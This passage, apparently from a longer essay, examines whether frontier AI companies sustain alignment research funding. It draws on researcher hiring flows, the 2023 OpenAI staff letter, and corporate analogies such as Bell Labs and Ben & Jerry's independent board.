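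The figures for moves between companies are more dramatic. Fortune (2025) reports SignalFire's finding that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to go the other way, and almost eleven times more likely to leave DeepMind for Anthropic than the reverse. Ratios like these can partly reflect the size of the companies. If one company has 1,000 engineers and another has 250, and 2% of each move to the other, 20 people go one way and 5 the other, a ratio of four to one with no difference in preference. SignalFire expected some imbalance, because Anthropic was a fashionable young company and DeepMind had many long-serving staff to recruit from, but it called the scale striking.

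SignalFire also gains when people think its data are valuable. Its *State of Talent Report* (2026) explains that SignalFire uses the same database, which tracks more than 650 million people, to help the startups it invests in find staff. This gives it no obvious reason to favour Anthropic, though. The larger problem for the hiring argument is that the figures combine alignment researchers with everyone else, so a company could keep 80% of its staff while losing most of the people who care about long-term risks.

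More recent moves go in different directions. The Business Index's *Anthropic Is Now DeepMind’s Top Talent Drain, Data Shows* (2026), from a business newsletter, reports that a quarter of the researchers who leave DeepMind join Anthropic. But *Google Loses Two Top AI Researchers To OpenAI & Anthropic* (Southern, 2026) describes two departures from Google in the same week of June 2026. John Jumper, known for the protein-folding system AlphaFold, went to Anthropic, while Noam Shazeer, who helped lead Google's Gemini models, went to OpenAI.

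### What researchers say and what they have won

People who leave over safety often say so in public, which makes their reasons easier to collect than those of people who leave for money. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and criticised its safety practices. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) quotes his warning that frontier companies were "gambling with our lives". His resignation shows that even the company with the strongest reputation for safety can lose staff over safety concerns. Several colleagues endorsed his concerns but kept their jobs.

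Reasons for joining a company are no easier to interpret. John Schulman said he was moving from OpenAI to Anthropic to focus on alignment, but Obsolete reports that he left about six months later for Murati's new company. Miles Brundage's departure from OpenAI is closer to what Stern studied, because he complained about limits on what he could publish there and gave up his job partly for the freedom to publish.

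Surveys can reach people who never announce their reasons. Most people in the survey that Trout cites wanted safety research to have more priority, but they were machine learning experts in general, not frontier companies' employees, and Trout's employer, an AI insurer, has an interest in such concern. Wanting more priority for a subject also doesn't mean someone would refuse a job over it. A petition called "pacing the frontier" comes closer to the relevant group. Curi reports that more than 1,000 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google backed it, but Anthropic alone has more than 2,500 employees and Google has far more. Signing a petition with many colleagues is also a much smaller sacrifice than resigning.

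Curi gives the most direct evidence that managers respond to this pressure. An OpenAI investor told her that chief executives must prioritise safety and embrace regulation to keep top researchers. This is the plainest statement of the business argument, since an investor wants the company to be worth more, but it comes from one anonymous person. Greg Brockman dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticised. Employees also say they helped push OpenAI towards supporting state regulation, and researchers complicated Anthropic's attempts to reach an agreement with the Pentagon.

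Staff may be claiming too much credit. OpenAI said that its policy positions depend on what it sees in its own technology, and people close to the companies told Curi that executives were also reacting to a political backlash against AI. Curi also took OpenAI's firing of three employees in October 2026, for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, as a sign that the company limits how much dissent it will tolerate. More importantly for funding, every success on this list concerns politics or government contracts. Researchers can win those arguments without taking compute from product teams, and there is no equally clear case of them forcing a company to give more compute to speculative work.

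### The November 2023 letter

Staff showed how much power they could have when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023. The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) reports that by the end of the following Monday, 747 of 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to quit and join Microsoft unless the remaining directors resigned and reinstated him. The board gave in to the pressure within days.

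The threat was credible because the signatories would have lost little by leaving. PYMNTS, a business news site, reports their claim that Microsoft had promised them all jobs. Fortune (2023) reports that Marc Benioff, head of the software company Salesforce, offered to match the pay of any OpenAI employee who applied. Signing also became safer as more people signed, since the board could hardly punish almost the whole company.

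Staying under the board, by contrast, could have cost employees a lot of money. OpenAI was arranging for them to sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, and the crisis put that sale in doubt. Fortune (2023) reports that investors had bought shares in April at a valuation of $29 billion. An employee whose stock was worth $1 million at the April price stood to get nearly $3 million for it, or perhaps very little if the company collapsed.

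Outsource Accelerator's *OpenAI employees threaten mass resignation over Altman’s dismissal* quotes the letter's complaint that the board had "undermined our mission and company", and many signatories may have meant it. The directors had not told them that safety was at issue, and an employee who thought OpenAI was the best company to develop AI safely had good reason to fear its collapse. Only 23 people didn't sign, while about 30 worked on the long-term risks of AGI by Daniel Kokotajlo's later estimate, so some of the people most worried about AI probably signed too. Employees had reason to sign whether they cared about the mission or the money, so the letter is weak evidence of their motives.

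It does show that staff power belongs to the majority. The employees used theirs to overturn the board in five days on behalf of Altman, the chief executive, whom the more safety-minded directors had tried to remove. The law professor Jesse Fried told Gioino that those directors had achieved the opposite of what they wanted, because Altman stayed and they lost their seats. Superalignment, the main programme of speculative research, made up only about 3% of the company. When it was short of chips the following spring, the rest of the staff made no comparable threat.

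A small group can have influence out of proportion to its size if the company can't replace its members. But alignment researchers who want to use that influence have to be willing to leave, and departures weaken those who remain. If a company loses its 20 most worried researchers to a rival, its remaining staff will press it less hard, and it will have less reason to fund speculative alignment research. The rival gains people who already agree with its leaders. This sorting can make funding more secure at one company while removing the pressure on all the others.

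### If researchers become less scarce

The hiring argument depends on how much a company loses when a researcher leaves. If that loss fell from $10 million to $2 million, the programme in the example would have to prevent 88 departures instead of 18 to pay for itself. A leader who had funded it only to keep staff would probably cancel it.

More people are entering the field. According to SignalFire's 2026 report, AI and machine learning specialists have grown by 39% as a share of engineers since the launch of ChatGPT, and research engineers by 28%. But SignalFire also found that pay for top engineers now rivals or exceeds that of directors, and that AI tools let one senior engineer do work that used to take several specialists. Large technology companies hire about 65% fewer new graduates than in 2019. For now, AI seems to be concentrating bargaining power in fewer people.

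That could change quickly once AI systems can do those people's work. If Anthropic carried out the plan Mowshowitz found in its S-1 to have AI build better AI, it would need far fewer researchers. Instead of matching a rival's offer, it could run more copies of a model, which couldn't leave. Staff would lose most of their leverage just as systems more capable than people arrived, which is when speculative alignment research is supposed to become useful. The company might still fund the research to protect its own operations, but it would no longer need to fund it to keep its staff.

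The workforce is changing too. According to SignalFire, frontier companies increasingly resemble other large technology companies, with big sales, finance and recruiting departments. Anthropic was advertising more than 500 jobs in August 2026, about 90 of them in sales and just over 60 in AI research and engineering. Employees who expect their bargaining power to fade have a reason to seek lasting rights now. Anthropic's Class E stock gives employees votes on a few matters, but how they use those votes will depend on who works there at the time.

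## Research and social missions at companies outside AI

Frontier AI companies are few and young, so any pattern among them could be due to chance. Older industries have thousands of companies and decades of records, which help show whether companies keep funding work with no clear profit after the people who wanted it leave. Few of these companies studied dangers that might never arise, but their records show how much a budget usually depends on one person.

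### Managers who move between companies

In *Managing with Style*, Bertrand and Schoar (2003) measured the influence of individual managers by following them from one employer to another. If a manager spends a whole career at one company and its research budget is always high, the cause could be the manager or the business. If the manager moves and the new employer's budget rises too, the manager is more likely to be the cause. The sample covered about 600 large American companies between 1969 and 1999, and just over 500 executives who had each spent at least three years at two or more of them.

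Bertrand and Schoar first predicted each company's spending from its usual level, the year, and its size, profits and cash flow, then tested whether knowing who the executives were improved the prediction. For research and development, the first set of factors explained 78% of the variation. Adding the chief executives raised this only to 79%, while adding finance chiefs and other senior executives, many of whom ran divisions, raised it to 83%.

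Managers also seemed to keep their spending habits when they changed companies. If a manager's first company spent one percentage point more on research than predicted, the second spent about 0.65 points more. As a check, Bertrand and Schoar pretended that each manager had joined the second company three years earlier than they really had. The 0.65 fell to 0.09, so the budget mostly changed after the manager arrived.

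The main objection is that boards choose managers to fit a plan. A board that wants more research may hire an executive known for it, and spending will rise after she arrives even if the board would have raised it under any executive. Bertrand and Schoar accepted that companies don't hire at random and did not claim to have measured a causal effect. They doubted that boards' choices explained everything, partly because the estimated effects of managers were no stronger without adjustments for each company's changing circumstances. But their check on timing can't rule out that a board waited for its new manager before carrying out its plan.

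Jarosiewicz and Ross (2023), in *Revisiting Managerial "Style"*, repeated the analysis and usually got weaker results. When they randomly assigned managers to companies where those managers had never worked, the results were generally as strong as with the real careers. One likely reason is that budgets change slowly. A company's spending tends to stay high or low for several years at a time, so whichever manager is assigned to those years appears responsible for it. The five-point improvement for research may therefore be mostly an illusion. Slow-changing budgets don't explain as easily why spending habits tend to follow managers, though boards' choices could still account for that.

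The method also leaves out most founders, because few of them later take a senior job at a second large company. It therefore can't be used to test whether founders like Dario Amodei or Demis Hassabis have more influence over research than a hired manager would.

### Chief executives who die or retire

One way to avoid the objection about boards is to study departures that no board planned. *Managers Who Lack Style* (2011), in which the finance researchers Fee, Hadlock and Pierce summarize their study, covers 8,615 American companies from 1990 to 2007. When a chief executive died, fell ill or retired in the normal way, the company's growth, investment, debt and profitability changed no more than usual.

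The published version of *Managers with and without Style* (Fee, Hadlock and Pierce, 2013) did find unusually large policy changes after other kinds of departure, and the changes were larger when the company probably had more candidates to choose from. It concluded that new chief executives can change a company's policies, but that boards expect those changes when they make the hire.

*Good and Bad CEOs* (Jenter, Matveyev and Roth, 2026) gives individuals more importance. It finds that many chief executives' deaths move the share price a lot, sometimes upwards, and that these movements predict later changes in operating performance. A chief executive can therefore matter a lot to a company's success even if its overall investment stays level after a death. A small research programme could also end without changing total investment much. For example, Anthropic could close a $200 million alignment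 programme with little effect on an annual budget of tens of billions.

The reason for a departure therefore matters as much as its date in the leadership-change test. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike left OpenAI after a conflict, and the people they had disagreed with decided what happened to their team, so its closure is evidence about the priorities of those who stayed as well as the influence of those who left. A sponsor who retired on good terms would provide a clearer test.

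### Corporate science after 1980

A company's research can also shrink because its business changes. In *The decline of science in corporate R&D*, Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi studied 4,068 publicly listed American companies between 1980 and 2006, all of which did research and development and had at least one patent. The companies' employees wrote or co-wrote 452,297 scientific articles in that time, but companies' participation in science declined. Part of the decline came from new companies that published little or nothing. Companies with established research programmes also cut back markedly, and high-quality publications fell most.

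Arora and colleagues doubt that companies published less mainly because they kept more of their research private. Figures from the US National Science Foundation support this view. Basic and applied research fell from 28% of corporate research and development in 1985 to 21% in 2009, with the rest going to product development.

Investors also came to value research less. Arora and colleagues estimated the value of a company's science from share prices and acquisition prices, and found that it fell while the value of patents held steady. Yet they found no sign that new inventions relied less on science, so the total benefit B in the funding rule seems to have held up while the captured share s fell. If the payoff explanation is right, companies should then have cut research, and they did, even where they had a long tradition of it.

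The reason the captured share fell is less clear. An earlier version of the study, *Killing the Golden Goose* (2015), linked the decline to globalisation and to companies' narrower range of businesses. Nelson argued that a company with a narrower range has fewer uses for an unexpected discovery. Xerox's laboratory, for example, invented the graphical user interface, but Apple and Microsoft made most of the money from it. Large companies could also buy more inventions from universities and startups. In a survey that Arora and colleagues cite, 49% of innovating companies said their most important new product had come from outside.

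The blog post *Killing the Golden Goose: Corporate R&D and Shareholder Value Ideology* argues instead that companies cut research because managers came to believe their job was to serve shareholders. The post is a weak source, but if it is right, managers' convictions caused part of the decline in research. The published study mentions managers' short-termism as a possible cause but does not test it.

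Frontier AI companies can't replace their own alignment research with outside work as easily as a chemical company can license a molecule, because outsiders often lack the necessary compute and access to unreleased models.

### Bell Labs before and after the break-up of AT&T

AT&T's Bell Laboratories, where William Shockley's team worked on the transistor, shows what can happen when a company's business changes but its leaders stay. Until 1984 AT&T provided most American telephone service as a regulated monopoly. Regulators let it charge enough to cover its costs, including much of the laboratory's research, and earn a reasonable return. Customers therefore paid for research that shareholders would have had to fund at an ordinary company. AT&T also made its own equipment and ran most of the network, so it could use a better component almost anywhere.

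AT&T gave up its local telephone companies on 1 January 1984 to settle an antitrust case. It kept Bell Labs and the long-distance business, where it faced growing competition. Charles Brown ran AT&T from 1979 to 1986, and Ian Ross ran Bell Labs from 1979 to 1991, so the same people were in charge before and after the break-up.

The earlier example of a $300 million programme shows how much such a change can matter. If a monopoly can recover 80% of the cost from its customers and capture 25% of the benefit, it risks only $60 million of its own money, and the programme breaks even at a probability of about 5%. If competition then forces it to pay the whole cost and cuts its share of the benefit to 10%, the break-even probability rises to about 60%. A leader who puts the chance of success at 30% would approve the programme before the change and cancel it afterwards, even though their beliefs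 and values stayed the same. These numbers are invented, but AT&T's incentives changed in the same direction.

Basic research at Bell Labs nevertheless continued for years. In 1985 Steven Chu and his colleagues there used lasers to cool atoms until they almost stopped moving, and Chu later shared a Nobel Prize for the work. In 1996 AT&T spun off its equipment business as Lucent, which took most of the laboratory. Lucent cut the laboratory back after the telecommunications crash of 2001 and merged with the French company Alcatel in 2006. The combined company withdrew from basic physics in 2008.

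A laboratory can therefore survive the loss of much of its business case, at least inside a company that is still rich. By the time of the deepest cuts, the leaders and the owner had changed and the company was short of money, so we can't tell from the later history which of these mattered most. The years just after 1984 are more informative and suggest that established staff and habits can protect research for a while. Frontier AI companies have no regulator who lets them pass research costs on to customers. Their nearest equivalent is fast growth, which makes it easy to fund projects with distant payoffs. A price war would test whether their alignment research is as durable.

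### Ben & Jerry's under Unilever

At Bell Labs, nobody outside management was responsible for protecting the research, but Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream company, made independent directors responsible for protecting its social mission. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) presents the company's history as a warning to investors in AI companies. The paper discloses that Fried was an expert witness in an arbitration connected with one of the disputes in that history.

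Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's in Vermont in 1978. They combined selling ice cream with commitments to decent wages, sustainable farming and charity. By 1999 the shares had lost nearly half their peak value, and in 2000 the consumer goods company Unilever bought the business. To secure the deal, Unilever agreed to an unusual 11-seat board. Unilever filled two seats, and the other nine went to independent directors who chose their own successors and could be removed only if a majority of them requested it. Unilever appointed the chief executive and controlled finance and operations, while the board was responsible for the social mission, brand integrity and charitable giving.

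For two decades the arrangement worked without open conflict. According to the board, its objections stopped Unilever from closing a Vermont factory in 2008. The sale agreement also required the company to keep giving to charity for at least ten years, and in 2025 the Ben & Jerry's Foundation was still receiving about $5 million a year. Unilever may have kept some of these commitments because the brand's reputation helped sell ice cream, so their survival doesn't prove the board forced Unilever to give up profit. But the charitable giving had a minimum term and a named group responsible for the money, and neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's known documents give alignment research those protections.

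The open conflict began in July 2021. The board wanted to end sales in territories beyond Israel's 1967 borders, but Israeli law barred the company's Israeli licensee, Avi Zinger, from refusing customers because of where they lived. The company announced that it would not renew his licence when it expired at the end of 2022. The chief executive, a Unilever appointee, had a line added to the announcement saying that Ben & Jerry's would stay in Israel under a different arrangement, and the board publicly objected.

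At least six American states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities, and New York's fund alone held $111 million of its shares. In June 2022 Unilever settled a lawsuit with Zinger by giving him permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the disputed territories. The board sued. Unilever settled that case too, with promises including $5 million for humanitarian and human rights groups, but the two sides were soon back in court over whether it had kept them. In June 2025 Unilever stopped funding the foundation, saying its trustees had resisted an audit.

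Unilever finished separating its ice cream business in December 2025. Ben & Jerry's new owner, the Magnum Ice Cream Company, limited the brand's directors to nine years, which forced out the chair, Anuradha Mittal, and two others. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct. Former directors have challenged the changes in court.

### Whether mission guardians defeat their own purpose

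Fried and Reiter conclude that the directors caused "double trouble" by harming Unilever's investors and turning a temporary licence into a permanent right to do what the directors had tried to stop. They argue that mission guardians can do too much, because nobody can replace them and no reward depends on whether they achieve their mission. This adds to the usual criticism that guardians give in to investors and do too little.

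The harm to investors is hard to measure. Fried and Reiter report that Unilever lost almost $10 billion of market value around the time of the announcement, but the company also published disappointing results then. One news report they cite for the fall has a headline about rising commodity prices. Another links the chief executive's later retirement to a failed deal and the arrival of an activist investor. The states' decisions to sell are better evidence because they were a direct response to the boycott.

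Their own reading of the contracts also weakens the claim about the mission. They argue that the company's historical mission covered matters such as sustainability and charity, and never the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. If so, the directors failed at a cause they had added themselves. The case then shows that guardians may reinterpret a mission, but it is weaker evidence that they damage the one the founders gave them. Reinterpretation is a serious risk for AI companies with missions as broad as benefiting humanity.

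Fried and Reiter see the same two problems in the failed attempt to fire Sam Altman in 2023, which put investors' money at risk and was followed by the departure of researchers worried about safety. But investors had already accepted much of this financial risk, since OpenAI had warned them that it would be wise to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation". No one can observe whether OpenAI became less safe than it would have been if the board had done nothing.

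Self-appointed directors still control OpenAI after its 2025 conversion, and Fried and Reiter think the risk of another crisis remains. They don't expect one soon. Holding OpenAI back would do less for the public now that its rivals have caught up, and its engineers could take an abandoned project elsewhere. Over decades, they expect the risk to grow because nobody can predict who will fill the board seats.

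Fried and Reiter considered Anthropic safer for investors because of a "kill switch", the power of a large enough majority of stockholders to end its trust. This power would make directors cautious even if stockholders never used it. Fried and Reiter wrote in May 2026, before Anthropic sold shares to the public. If Mowshowitz is right that founders and employees together can now overrule the trust, outside investors have lost much of this protection and, by Fried and Reiter's reasoning, face a greater risk from the guardians than the paper suggests.

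The largest weakness in Fried and Reiter's evidence is the small sample. They found only three companies with guardians whose missions conflicted sharply with investors' interests, and only at Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI did investors have no way to remove the guardians. Both companies had a crisis, but even if each board had only a 22% chance of failing, both would fail about one time in twenty. Ben & Jerry's also went two decades before its crisis, so a study in 2020 could have counted it as a success. Fried told Gioino that other companies might copy Anthropic if its arrangement worked for 10 or 15 years.

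Fried and Reiter exclude two older companies controlled by foundations or trusts, the chocolate maker Hershey and the drug company Novo Nordisk. Hershey's profits support a school, and Novo Nordisk's help pay for medical research and other causes. The guardians of both companies need them to make money, so they have little reason to fight the investors.

Novo Nordisk's arrangement suggests another way to pay for speculative alignment research, in which a foundation spends its share of a company's profits on work the company would have no reason to fund. The OpenAI Foundation, which owns 26% of OpenAI's stock, could do this without persuading product managers that the research will make money. It would still need the company's cooperation for any experiment on an unreleased model, and its directors could decide to spend the money on something else.
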